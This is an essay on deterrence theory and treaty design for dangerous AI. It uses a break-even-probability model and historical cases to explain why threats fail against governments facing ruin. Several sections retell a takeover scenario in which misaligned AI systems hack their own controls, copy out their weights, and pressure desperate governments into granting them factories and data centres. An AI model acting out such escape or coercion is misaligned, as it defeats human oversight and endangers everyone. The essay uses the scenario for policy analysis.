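# Why Threats Fail Against Actors Facing Ruin, and What This Means for International Rules on Dangerous AI

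## Deterrence, denial and the actor with nothing left to lose

Deterrence is the attempt to stop someone from doing something by making them expect to regret it. States rely heavily on it because no world police force can arrest a government that breaks a treaty. Usually the most other governments can do is threaten it with sanctions, isolation or bombing, which works only if it still has something to lose.

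Suppose a government is a few weeks from losing a war. Its army is breaking up, and its leaders expect the victors to put them on trial and hang them. An AI system offers to run their drones and air defences far better than their own officers can, in return for control of a large data centre and some factories. Nobody in the government can check the system's real goals, and it may well turn on them once it has what it asked for. A treaty the government signed in better times forbids the deal, and the other signatories have promised sanctions, air strikes and prosecution for anyone who accepts.

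The treaty in this example forbids *empowering* an *untrusted AI*. An AI system is untrusted if its user cannot verify its aims and it might turn against that user. Empowering it means giving it control over weapons, infrastructure, computing power or decisions that people could not easily take back. The leaders expect to be hanged if they obey the treaty, so even penalties that look severe add very little to the threat they already face.

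### Three ways to stop someone

*What Deters and Why* (2018), a study by the research organisation RAND, sets out definitions of deterrence that range from military threats alone to any mix of threats and inducements. Under all of them, the deterrer tries to change how an actor weighs an act against its alternatives.

The usual way of dividing the subject comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who set it out in a 1959 research monograph and again in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). *Deterrence by punishment* means dissuading an actor by threatening to make it worse off if it acts. The actor may be sure that it would succeed. A shoplifter who could easily walk out with a coat leaves it on the rail for fear of a fine and a criminal record. Snyder's military example was Europe in the Cold War. NATO's ground forces were much weaker than the Soviet Union's, so the alliance depended on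 an American threat to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons (Aihito Yamashita, *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*).

*Deterrence by denial* means dissuading an actor by convincing it that the act will probably fail. A burglar who sees a steel door and an alarm moves on to the next house. Generals may similarly conclude that their tanks would not get through the divisions dug in across the border.

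The line between punishment and denial is blurry, as Snyder admitted. A strong defence kills many attackers, which is a kind of punishment, and Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a lecture on deterrence, counts a defence as denial even when the attacker could still win, but only with unacceptable losses. Denial tends to be easier to believe. Yamashita reasons that nuclear retaliation does enormous damage but invites the same in return, so the punisher may well hesitate. An army under attack has less reason to hesitate.

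*Denial of capability* makes the act impossible by keeping the physical or technical means out of reach, so it doesn't depend on persuading the actor. A friend who takes a drunk driver's car keys doesn't have to win the argument. A state that cannot get enriched uranium, or the machines to make it, cannot build a uranium bomb, however badly it wants one.

This third category has roots in the same literature. Snyder held that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, drew a similar line between coercion and brute force. Schelling wrote that force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, but "suffering requires a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose". A driver who barges into a junction relies on other drivers valuing their cars and their limbs, which doesn't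 work against a vehicle with nobody in it. Snyder and Schelling were mostly thinking of fighting off an enemy who has already acted. Denial of capability applies the same idea before the enemy has the means to act.

Schelling uses jail as an example of an institution that can do both jobs. Its success at keeping criminals off the street is measured by how many people it holds, and its success at frightening would-be criminals by how few people have to go there.

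A treaty drafter who confuses "deterrence by denial" with "denial of capability" will overrate what a treaty can do. Deterrence by denial works by persuading the actor that an attempt would fail, so a steel door that only looks solid deters burglars as well as a real one until somebody pushes it. For denial of capability, the door has to hold. The difference matters a great deal with a desperate actor, who may push on a door that a comfortable one would leave alone. Even a desperate actor will give up if the odds are poor enough, and that threshold can be calculated as the *break-even chance*, the probability of success above which breaking the rule looks better to the actor than obeying it.

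### Baseline and floor

Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial both depend on how an adversary compares complying with defying. In *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, Gary Schaub (2009) describes the adversary as working out what each is worth and choosing the better one. Punishment adds to the costs of defying, and denial reduces its benefits. Schaub also notes that American planners during the Cold War studied at length what would happen to an adversary that attacked, but rarely asked what would happen to one that held back.

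An actor's *baseline* is the outcome it expects if it obeys the rule. Its *floor* is the worst outcome it can suffer, by its own ranking, so no punishment can leave it worse off than that. The gap between the two limits how much a punisher can threaten to take away.

Suppose we score outcomes from 0 to 100, with the floor at 0. A secure government that expects 80 if it obeys has 80 points to lose, and a coalition that can credibly threaten to take half of them has a lot of leverage. The leaders in the losing war expect perhaps 2, so the most that any coalition can take from them is 2 points, whether it threatens them with ten bombers or a thousand. An actor whose baseline is this close to its floor is an *actor facing ruin*.

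Criminal law ran into this problem long ago. In "The True Sources of Coercive Leverage", the closing chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) summarises research finding that even if the death penalty deters a first murder, it does not deter later ones, because the extra penalty for each further killing is about zero. Harsher law can even backfire. If robbers faced execution, more of them might kill their victims, since killing a witness would add nothing to their punishment.

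An actor's floor depends on its own ranking of outcomes. For a dictator who cares only about staying alive, the floor is execution. One who also cares about family, or about whether the nation survives, has a lower floor and so more to lose, including from what the AI system might do. The floor also depends on whose ranking is used. A country usually survives losing a war, but the few people who decide whether to take the deal may not. Schaub notes that analysts tend to focus on the external gains and losses from a state's choice and neglect the domestic ones, such as a leadership's loss of power. The domestic ones probably matter most to a government on the edge of collapse.

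The RAND study gives some reason to think that bad baselines are a common cause of failure. It concludes that deterrence fails as often because the aggressor is paranoid and desperate as because it is opportunistic. States often ignore a threat because of what they expect to suffer if they do nothing. The study covers invasions by states, and nobody has a comparable set of cases for AI, but the choice between acting and holding back has the same structure in both cases.

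### The promise inside every threat

A low baseline weakens a threat because the target has less to gain by complying. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gives the example of a man with a gun who says "One more step and I shoot". This can deter only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't". Otherwise he expects to be shot either way and has no reason to stop. Schelling also describes a father who warns a child that bad behaviour will make him angry, only for another child to point out that "Daddy's mad already".

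The second half of the threat is an *assurance*, a believable promise that an actor that obeys will be spared. Without it, the threat may make things worse. Christopher McCallion (2025), in *Grand strategy*, an explainer on deterrence, observes that a state that expects to be shot whatever it does may make a desperate grab for the gun.

Pauly's account of Japan in 1941 shows how this can happen between great powers. The United States cut off exports that had supplied about 80 per cent of Japan's oil. In late August the Japanese ambassador offered significant concessions, and on 3 September President Roosevelt answered with two further conditions. On 6 September Japan's prime minister told an imperial conference that a permanent embargo would gradually weaken the country's defences. Talks restarted in November, and on the 26th Roosevelt added ten more demands. By then, in Pauly's reading,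 Japan's leaders had concluded that the embargo would stay whatever they did. Pauly quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found that these leaders compared attacking the United States to a desperate operation on a patient with a terminal disease.

Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion fully explains a war begun by a fanatical and militaristic government. The embargo was also meant to make Japan change course, whereas deterrence is meant only to keep an actor from moving. Assurances are usually harder to make believable when demanding a change of course than in deterrence because, as Schelling argues, a deterrer proves its promise every day it doesn't shoot. Still, Japan's leaders attacked even though they knew they were weaker than the United States, so it is hard to see what an even heavier American threat would have added.

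Washington could have lifted its embargo on Japan, but the treaty's signatories in the opening example do not control the army closing in on the capital. They can sincerely promise to leave the government alone if it obeys, and keep that promise, but the enemy will still hang its leaders. Pauly describes a related problem with "spoilers", other parties who will punish the target even after it gives in. An assurance from the signatories would have to cover what the enemy does after victory, and it is hard to make such a promise believable.

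### How a losing side might empower an AI

The offer in the opening example follows a scenario from *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Shulman is a researcher who has thought for many years about how AI systems might take power from people. His scenario starts in a world where the most capable systems have aims their makers did not intend and would take over if they saw a good opportunity.

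Shulman's story begins with computer security. The tools that train, monitor and restrain an AI system are software, so a system that can hack the servers it runs on can switch off its own controls. It can also copy out its *model weights*, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with enough chips can then run the copy. At that point the system has great skill but almost no physical power, and people can still bomb the data centres.

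So the AI systems look for partners. In Shulman's scenario, the United States and its allies are in the lead, and the systems approach governments on bad terms with the world order, such as North Korea's, or great powers that have fallen behind, such as Russia or China. They ask for physical infrastructure, workers to build robots, and server farms under the systems' own control. In return, they offer technology that would let the country catch up. Some of it would bring benefits that the government could check at once, which helps with the problem of trust. The systems also threaten that if the government refuses, the leading powers will pull further ahead or somebody else will take the deal.

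Patel objected to the bargain as most people would, by asking what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Patel could imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang that needed a server farm, but hoped that even Russia or China would not knowingly strike such a Faustian bargain.

"One might hope that," Shulman replied, and then listed the arguments an AI could use. It could say that it had no quarrel with humanity and only wanted to pursue its own goals, and that treating its partners well afterwards would require little of it. Shulman thinks this would be "not totally unbelievable". It could point out again that others might accept. It could also threaten a whole country, or threaten to kill one leader that day unless he cooperated. It might make all these arguments with more skill, and with more stolen information about the person it was negotiating with, than any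 human negotiator has ever had.

The weakest part of this reply is its heavy reliance on superhuman persuasion. Shulman says elsewhere in the interview that people resist persuasion fairly well and that none of these tools is a magic weapon. But the AI would not need to be exceptionally persuasive if the leaders it approached were desperate enough. Earlier, Patel had asked whether governments wouldn't rather see most of their people die than surrender to an AI that meant to take over. Shulman answered by comparing certain death now with a promise that might be true. Patel's objection seems right about a secure government, which would be risking a good position on a stranger's word. The same gamble could be quite sensible for leaders who expect to be hanged, because their alternative is death.

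Shulman's historical parallel is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. Local people made up the overwhelming majority of the force that brought the empire down. They resented its rule enough to side with newcomers whose intentions they could not check, and over time the Spaniards subjugated them too. We can't infer from one precedent among humans how likely such a bargain is with an AI, and Shulman offers it only as a reason to find the scenario more plausible.

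Shulman expects that a faction that allied with such a system could very quickly become too dangerous to attack, as the AI improved its weapons and then its industry. If that is right, a treaty's signatories would have only a short time to carry out their air strikes before the strikes became suicidal. The faction's leaders could foresee this, so they would have even less reason to fear punishment after the deal.

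## How to calculate whether a threat can still work

Leaders who expect to be executed may still have a little to lose, and a treaty drafter needs to know how much the threat of losing it can deter them. The drafter can estimate this roughly by comparing what an actor expects if it obeys the rule with what it expects, on average, if it breaks the rule.

### The break-even chance

The calculation uses five numbers. *B* is the actor's baseline, and *F* is its floor. *S* is its payoff if the forbidden act succeeds, and *q* is the chance of success. The last, *r*, is the chance that other states respond to a failed attempt by pushing the actor down to its floor. All five are the actor's own estimates, because its decision depends on what it believes.

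An actor that obeys gets B. If it breaks the rule, it gets S with probability q. With probability 1 − q the attempt fails, and the actor then falls to F if the punishers reach it, or goes back to B if they don't. The average value of an attempt is therefore

qS + (1 − q)[rF + (1 − r)B]

The actor obeys if this comes to no more than B. Taking B away from both sides and rearranging leaves a simpler condition:

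q(S − B) ≤ (1 − q)r(B − F)

The left side is what the actor could gain over its baseline, weighted by the chance of gaining it. The right side is what it could lose, weighted by the chance that it fails and the punishers catch it. The break-even chance, q*, is the value of q that makes the two sides equal:

q* = r(B − F) / [(S − B) + r(B − F)]

Suppose F is 0, S is 100 and r is 0.5. A secure state with a baseline of 90 can gain only 10 points and could lose 90. Halving the 90 to allow for the chance of escaping punishment gives 45, and 45 / (10 + 45) is about 82 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for a state that is losing a war and for one whose leaders are all but doomed. The last column shows the results if punishment is certain.

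| Actor | Baseline | Break-even chance, r = 0.5 | Break-even chance, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure state | 90 | 82% | 90% |
| Losing state | 10 | 5% | 10% |
| Doomed state | 1 | 0.5% | 1% |

The scores are invented, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the gap between the rows remains even if the scores change quite a lot. If the best outcome the doomed leaders can hope for is exile, which they score at 20 rather than 100, their break-even chance is still under 3 per cent.

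An attempt can be worth making even when its prospects look very poor. With a 5 per cent chance of success, it is worth about 5.5 points on average to the doomed leaders, while obeying is worth only 1. Schaub quotes a warning in American military doctrine that deterrence can fail in this way.

### Why heavier and surer punishments run out

Heavier penalties cannot lower F, but the signatories can still try to make punishment more certain. This helps in proportion to B − F, so it helps least when the actor's baseline is already close to the floor, which is when the drafter most needs a deterrent. Raising the chance of punishment from 50 to 100 per cent moves the doomed state's break-even chance only from 0.5 to 1 per cent. When r is 1, the formula becomes (B − F) / (S − F), which is the baseline's height above the floor as a fraction of the distance from floor to prize. No threat to punish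 failure can raise the break-even chance above that. A government a tenth of the way from floor to prize will take a one-in-nine chance of success even if it knows that failure means destruction.

Research on offenders gives some support to the idea that certain punishment does little to deter people with few alternatives. Open Philanthropy's *The impacts of incarceration on crime* reviews the evidence on HOPE, a probation scheme in Hawaii that answers violations such as missed drug tests with swift and predictable sanctions. HOPE cut the share of probationers arrested for a new crime from 47 to 21 per cent. Four American counties then copied the scheme and mostly delivered swift and certain sanctions, but the share arrested fell only from 44 to 40 per cent. A fifth copy, in Delaware, hardly reduced arrests at all. The review suggests that most people who commit crimes probably have few other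 options because of poverty, addiction or mental illness. This is a guess, and the review found no agreement among researchers about why the copies disappointed.

The formula assumes that the punishers act only after a failed attempt. They might also punish a successful one, which would make success worth less. Suppose each state is sure the act will succeed. A 10 per cent chance of being bombed down to the floor afterwards is enough to deter the secure state, which would be risking 90 points to gain 10. The losing state would need to expect a 90 per cent chance, and the doomed state 99 per cent. If Shulman is right that a faction allied with a powerful AI would soon be too dangerous to attack, no coalition could promise punishment with anything near that certainty.

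### Deterrence by denial weakens too

Deterrence by denial runs into the same problem, because a bad enough baseline makes very poor chances of success acceptable.

Suppose that better defences cut the chance of success from 40 to 20 per cent. The secure state would not try in either case, because it needs an 82 per cent chance. The losing state would try in both cases, because even at 20 per cent an attempt is worth 24 points to it on average, compared with its baseline of 10. Halving the chance of success here changes the decision only for actors with baselines between about 33 and 57. An expensive defence programme could therefore do a lot to deter middling adversaries without deterring desperate ones at all.

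The defences would have to stop about 19 attempts in 20 to dissuade the losing state, and about 199 in 200 to dissuade the doomed state. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches a similar conclusion about a proposal for rival states to sabotage each other's dangerous AI projects. It argues that denial may be too weak a deterrent unless it makes failure almost certain, mainly because the prize might be world domination. In the formula, a huge prize and a terrible baseline both lower the break-even chance, and a losing great power might face both.

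An international rule has to hold against everyone, so even a defence that stops 19 attempts in 20 may not be good enough. If ten desperate governments each made one independent attempt, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

### When the attempt itself is expensive

An actor may have to give something up just to make the attempt. Schaub, following the strategist Lawrence Freedman, separates what an actor gives up to carry out an act from what it gives up to enforce the result afterwards. For example, the leaders of the losing state might have to choose between using their last fuel to fly their families abroad and using it to power the AI's data centre. If they choose the data centre, they give up the flight whether or not the AI saves them.

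A loss like this deters more than a threat of the same size, because it is certain and nobody has to enforce it. Suppose the flight takes away 5 of the losing state's 10 points. Success is then worth 95, an unpunished failure is worth 5, and a punished failure is still worth 0. The break-even chance of success rises from 5 to 8 per cent. If the attempt used up all 10 points, the break-even chance would rise to 11 per cent.

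These changes are small because an actor with little left has little to lose. If the attempt would require the leaders to give up something they value at 50 points and could keep by obeying, then their baseline was already at least 50, and whoever scored it at 10 overlooked something the leaders cared about. An analyst who wants to know whether a government is really desperate should therefore ask what it would have to sacrifice to make the deal.

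### When the AI itself is the punishment

So far, we have assumed that success means the AI saves its partners and keeps its side of the bargain. An untrusted AI might instead turn on them. That danger works like a punishment for success, but no other state has to carry it out.

If *d* is the chance of betrayal and *L* is the actor's score for losing control of the AI, a successful attempt is worth (1 − d)S + dL. If the leaders consider losing control as bad as their own defeat, L is 0, and the results are the same as for punishment after success. Even if the AI is otherwise certain to deliver, the secure state refuses the deal once the risk of betrayal passes 10 per cent. The losing state accepts a risk of up to 90 per cent, and the doomed state up to 99. All three governments could therefore fully believe the same warning about the AI, and it could still restrain only the secure state.

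Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that great powers might reason similarly. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. They argue that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test, when some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

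The formula shows how far apart these attitudes are. For the secure state in the example to refuse any risk above three in a million, it must rate loss of control more than 3 million points below success, even though it rates its own destruction only 100 points below. Compton's limit makes sense for someone who gives weight to the loss of all humanity and can accept not running the test. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Germany had already been defeated by the time of the test.

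A slogan is weak evidence of what officials would do when faced with a real choice. But the passage shows that an actor can face ruin without losing a battle. A prosperous government that believes second place means subjugation has a baseline close to the worst possible outcome, so it may gamble as the losing state does.

Leaders who care about more than their own survival are easier to restrain. Suppose the doomed leaders score total victory at 100 and their own execution at 0, but believe that a runaway AI would kill everyone and score that at −100. The worst outcome they face is now −100, although the treaty's signatories can still threaten them with nothing worse than 0. They would refuse the deal with the AI if they put the risk of betrayal above about 50 per cent, compared with 99 per cent before. They would refuse at a risk of 10 per cent only if they scored everyone's death at about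 −890 or lower. So it may be worth persuading desperate leaders that the AI is dangerous, but only if they care a great deal about the other people it would harm.

Even then, they might expect somebody else to take the same gamble. Obeying would not protect their people from a runaway AI released by a rival, so the danger would be a much weaker reason to refuse the deal. Shulman's imagined AI exploits this by telling each government that others may accept.

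### The same problem in criminal and accident law

In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, the eighteenth-century Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued that a punishment is sufficient to deter a crime if its harm exceeds the good the offender expects from the crime, counting both the certainty of the punishment and the loss of the expected gain. He also recognised that this harm has a limit. Rulers had invented many kinds of torment, but "the human frame can suffer only to a certain degree".

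Robbers who already face execution may as well kill their witnesses, because the law adds no penalty for the murder. Economists call an added penalty for a worse crime *marginal deterrence*. Beccaria saw the same flaw in any law that punishes unequal crimes equally. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars and "had just as well take $5,000".

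Under California's Three Strikes law, an offender with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for almost any further felony, so a theft could carry roughly the same sentence as a robbery. *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (Iyengar, 2008) found that offenders who were eligible for a third strike became 9 percentage points more likely to commit violent crimes. This finding is about the kind of crime they chose, so the law may still have reduced the total number of crimes.

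A treaty on dangerous AI could repeat this mistake by setting the same penalty for lending an AI one data centre as for giving it command of the army. A government that had done the first would then face no extra penalty for doing the second. Drafters can avoid this by grading penalties so that the heaviest applies only to the worst acts. Grading doesn't help deter a government that already faces the heaviest penalty for other reasons.

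Accident law has a closer parallel, because it deals with people who start out with too little to lose. Courts can order someone who causes harm to pay for it, but they can't collect more than the person has. Lawyers call someone who can't pay in full *judgment proof*. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The person's assets correspond to B − F.

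In Shavell's model, people decide how much to spend on care, which makes an accident less likely. Suppose a guard rail costs $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 to 5 per cent. It prevents $5,000 of harm on average, so it is worth building. But owners can't lose more than their assets. An owner with $30,000 expects to save $1,500 by building the rail, and will build it. An owner with $10,000 expects to save only $500, which is less than the rail costs, and so won't. Shavell proved that if courts make people pay for every accident they cause, those with low enough assets will take no care at all.

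The result is different under a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they were careless. Some people whose assets could not cover the harm will still take proper care, because doing so frees them from liability. An assurance that a state will not be attacked if it obeys works in the same way. Suppose the secure state has no such assurance, and thinks other countries are 50 per cent likely to bomb it whether it obeys or tries and fails. The threat then gives it no reason to obey, and its break-even chance falls from 82 per cent to zero.

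Shavell's remedies also have rough equivalents between states. Courts could require people to own a minimum amount before they take part in a dangerous activity, much as other countries could try to raise a desperate state's baseline. The law can hold someone else responsible, such as an employer or parent company. A treaty could similarly punish a desperate government's patrons and suppliers, but Shavell's condition would still apply, so they would need assets of their own at stake and some control over what the government does. Prison works on people without money because they still have their freedom to lose, but leaders awaiting execution don't have that either. Regulators can require safety measures before the activity starts, which is the closest equivalent to denial of capability. Shavell points out that this works only as well as regulators can choose the right measures.

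Experiments with the police suggest that what people have to lose affects how they respond to punishment. In the 1980s, researchers tested whether arresting suspects for minor domestic violence made them less likely to do it again. Sherman and Harris (2015) summarise five repeats of the original experiment, in which arrest consistently reduced reoffending among suspects who had jobs but doubled it among the unemployed. The model can explain why a threat would have no effect on someone with no job to lose, but not why an arrest would increase reoffending, so anger or humiliation may also have played a part. Employed and unemployed suspects may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers did not decide who had a job.

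### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that actors weigh outcomes by their probabilities and choose the option with the better average. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people don't do this. According to their *prospect theory*, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, often what they have now or used to have. They tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to seek it when they stand to lose. Most of their subjects preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average.

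A government that compares its position with its position before the war will see obeying as a certain loss. If prospect theory is right, such a government might gamble at even worse odds than the formula implies. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, so doomed leaders might treat a 1 per cent chance as though it were several times larger.

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated most of the original 1979 experiment with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results held for 94 per cent of the questions, though the effects were mostly smaller. The switch from avoiding risk over gains to seeking it over losses replicated least reliably, appearing in 73 per cent of the tests across questions and countries, while the other five effects replicated in every country. One of the comparisons used to test the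 switch replicated in only 16 per cent of countries. Ruggeri and colleagues attributed this to the particular questions, because people had no clear preference between the options.

Researchers also dispute what these experiments measure. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value complicated but riskless payments and found the same patterns, so much of the behaviour might come from confusion rather than attitudes to risk. Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, replied that the result came from the 75 per cent of subjects who had got comprehension questions wrong. On the blog Data Colada, they add that most of the other subjects valued the riskless payments correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Oprea answered that even among subjects who had made no errors in training,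 those who made more valuation mistakes with riskless payments also made more with lotteries.

A drafter doesn't have to settle whether a leader gambles out of confusion or by preference, because both are equally dangerous, though good advisers might help the confused leader more. All these experiments used questions about money, and nobody knows how well they predict the decisions of a collapsing government. Prospect theory could make deterrence somewhat less likely to work, but the break-even chances of 5 and 0.5 per cent don't depend on it.

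Caution might make a state easier to deter. The *Refining MAIM* essay notes that states are often risk-averse, so a high chance of failure could deter one even when the average outcome favours trying. It adds that stakes as high as national survival might instead encourage leaders to assume the worst and act first. The formula accounts for caution through the scores. A cautious dictator who would rather have a small pension in exile than gamble for an empire gives the pension a high score, so he was never close to the floor. A leader who expects no pension has very little to lose by gambling, however cautious he is.

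The formula also treats a government as a single actor that dislikes being threatened, but Schaub describes governments that act abroad mainly to strengthen their position at home. Such a government may want a hostile reaction, because it silences moderates and rallies supporters. If so, a public threat of air strikes could make defiance more attractive. Schaub suggests quieter measures, such as protecting likely targets, which give the leaders no enemy to point to.

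Whether a threat works depends on how likely the leaders think their plan is to succeed, and they may have no good way to judge. In Shulman's scenario, the AI that wants the data centre is also the one telling them what it could do with it. The AI would have to persuade the secure state's leaders that the plan had more than an 80% chance of success, while the doomed leaders would only have to believe it had a 0.5% chance.

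## How to tell whether an actor is really beyond deterrence

No outsider knows a government's baseline or floor, and governments often have reasons to mislead people about them. A regime may exaggerate its desperation to win concessions from opponents who fear what it will do next, or hide it so that its generals don't defect. Outsiders therefore have to infer from circumstances whether a threat can still work, and four questions cover most of what they need to know.

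1. What does the actor expect if it obeys?
2. Who decides, and is it that person or the state that faces ruin?
3. What could a punisher still take away?
4. Does the forbidden act offer a real escape?

An analyst can make a first estimate of the actor's baseline from what the actor expects to happen if it obeys. The analyst should use the actor's own forecast, even if it is paranoid.

The analyst also needs to know whether to use the leaders' baseline or their country's. A defeat that the country survives may still ruin its leaders. But leaders with foreign bank accounts and a plane on the runway may be fairly safe even if their country collapses, and a threat to the accounts and the plane can still deter them.

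Analysts can check their first estimate by asking what a punisher could still take away. An analyst who lists a leader's troubles can easily overlook what he has left, such as a family in a safe place or a decent chance of exile.

Finally, an actor with nothing to lose still needs a reason to act. If the forbidden act can't rescue it, the chance of success falls below even a very low break-even point. Revenge is the exception, because a leader who wants to ruin his enemies along with himself doesn't need the act to save him.

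A threat of punishment is very unlikely to work when the decision-makers expect ruin even if they obey, have nothing else a punisher could threaten, and see the forbidden act as a way out. This combination is rarer than people imply when they talk about "desperate regimes."

### Egypt in 1973

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967 and still held it in 1973. Its threat to beat Egypt again if Egypt attacked rested more on its reputation than on any particular warning. On 6 October that year, Egypt attacked anyway, sending its army across the Suez Canal while Syria struck in the north.

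Israeli intelligence had rated an Egyptian attack as unlikely since the ceasefire of August 1970, and Washington accepted its assessments, according to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*. The assessments rested on an assumption known in Israel as "the concept", which The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies* describes as the belief that Egypt would not start a war it was certain to lose. An Egyptian envoy had warned that war would come if diplomacy made no progress. But Henry Kissinger, who led American diplomacy, thought that President Anwar Sadat could not resort to force and would end up worse off if he did, according to the former diplomat Martin Indyk.

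All this reasoning was about what would happen if Egypt attacked. The alternative was to leave things as they were. According to the Israeli historian Zaki Shalom (2024), Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, thought the superpowers' wish to avoid conflict suited the country very well, since it wanted to keep the status quo as long as possible. For Sadat, the same calm meant that nobody would ever make Israel leave Sinai.

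In *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), written with Robert Jervis and Richard Ned Lebow, the political scientist Janice Gross Stein examined Egypt's decision to attack Israel in 1973. In her account, Egypt's leaders knew that Israel was stronger but went to war because they had come to see doing nothing as politically and economically intolerable. The closed Suez Canal earned no tolls, and a huge army sat idle at great expense. Sadat had promised that 1971 would be the "year of decision", but it had passed without one.

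Egypt's prospects were bad if it held back, and Sadat, who made the decision, was personally at risk. But Egypt could still lose its army, the cities along the canal and its government. Israel and Kissinger mainly misjudged whether the attack offered a way out. They assumed success meant retaking Sinai by force, which was almost impossible. Sadat wanted only to gain a foothold on the far bank, under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and so force the great powers to take up the dispute.

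A modest change in the value an actor places on the status quo can matter a lot in such a case. Suppose Sadat scored a lost war at 0 and the return of Sinai through diplomacy at 80. If he scored the status quo at 60, an attack would have needed a 75 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. If he scored it at 30, a 38 per cent chance would have been enough.

The gamble nearly failed, because by late October Israeli forces had cut off Egypt's Third Army, which then depended on Israel for food and water. But according to the political scientist Ofer Israeli, the White House concluded after the war that the status quo was dangerous. The United States then mediated, and by 1982 Egypt had recovered the whole Sinai Peninsula.

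Some scholars doubt that the 1973 war was simply a failure of deterrence. *McNair Paper Number 45* (1995), a study of Israeli deterrence, treats it as a case of "designing around" a threat. The paper also examines how far opportunity, rather than need, drove Egypt's earlier decisions to fight. Israel's strength did limit Egypt's aims in 1973, since Sadat did not plan to march on Tel Aviv. Drafters of AI rules should expect similar behaviour. A government that fears the full penalty may look for a smaller deal with an AI that would still get the government most of what it needs.

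### Iraq in 1991

In January 1991 Iraq was occupying Kuwait, and an American-led coalition was about to drive it out. President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein, warning him not to use chemical or biological weapons, wreck Kuwait's oil fields or sponsor terrorism against any member of the coalition. The letter, in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991), threatened "a terrible price" if he did any of these things. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Eases Up on Timing for a Full Pullout* reported that Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, refused to accept the letter at a meeting in Geneva because he found it disrespectful. The White House then published it.

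Iraq ignored much of this. Its forces released oil into the Gulf in January and set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti wells before they left. Its agents also attempted a few terrorist attacks, which did little damage. But Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons. *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (Golov, 2017) notes that none of the 43 missiles Iraq fired at Israeli cities carried an unconventional warhead.

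The letter threatened Saddam over all these acts, so why did he commit some and not others? He made the choice himself. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that later investigated Iraq's weapons, found that he took major strategic decisions alone, and his former advisers described him as rational and deliberate.

Saddam also had a reasonable chance of surviving. In *Excerpts from the President's letter to Saddam Hussein*, published in Time, Bush promised that Iraq's military would "escape destruction" if it left Kuwait. That offer lapsed when the bombing began, but the coalition's declared aim was still to free Kuwait, not to take Baghdad. If Saddam accepted defeat and kept his chemical weapons in storage, he could expect to stay in power.

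This left the coalition with something large to take away. Secretary of State James Baker wrote in his memoir *The Politics of Diplomacy* (1995) that he told Aziz the United States would aim to remove the regime if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Baker also deliberately left the impression that America might reply with nuclear weapons, although Bush had decided against it. Neither response seemed likely over burning oil. By the time most of the wells were alight, Iraq had already suffered weeks of bombing and was losing Kuwait anyway, so it probably thought it was already suffering the "terrible price" for burning them. Bush had set a single vague penalty for very different acts, the mistake Beccaria saw in laws that punish unequal crimes equally.

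The benefits differed too. Smoke made it harder for aircraft to find Iraqi troops, and the fires denied the victors Kuwait's wealth. Chemical weapons would have killed people without doing much to stop an army equipped with masks and protective suits.

Historians disagree about how much the threats mattered. Golov tested a range of explanations against captured Iraqi records and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* concludes that deterrence succeeded, though for a mixture of reasons, and rejects the idea that technical problems alone held Iraq back. That January, the head of Iraq's weapons programmes told Saddam that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready. Iraq had also shown that its missiles could reach their targets.

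Other records suggest that Saddam was saving these weapons for a worse situation. The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* quotes captured recordings in which he said that chemical and biological weapons were all he had and that he would have to use them. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) opens with his January 1991 vow never to bow, "even if we have to destroy everybody".

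Iraq had also made arrangements in case Saddam could no longer give orders. An Iraqi missile commander's memoir, on the CIA's website, describes a presidential order that January to prepare to launch warheads at specific enemy targets because the Americans might launch a massive strike. United Nations inspectors reported in 1995 that Iraq said its commanders had advance authority to fire chemical and biological warheads if Baghdad came under nuclear attack. They added that this did not rule out other plans for using the warheads. Some analysts, drawing partly on defectors' accounts, think the orders also applied if the commanders lost contact with Baghdad or the city was about to fall.

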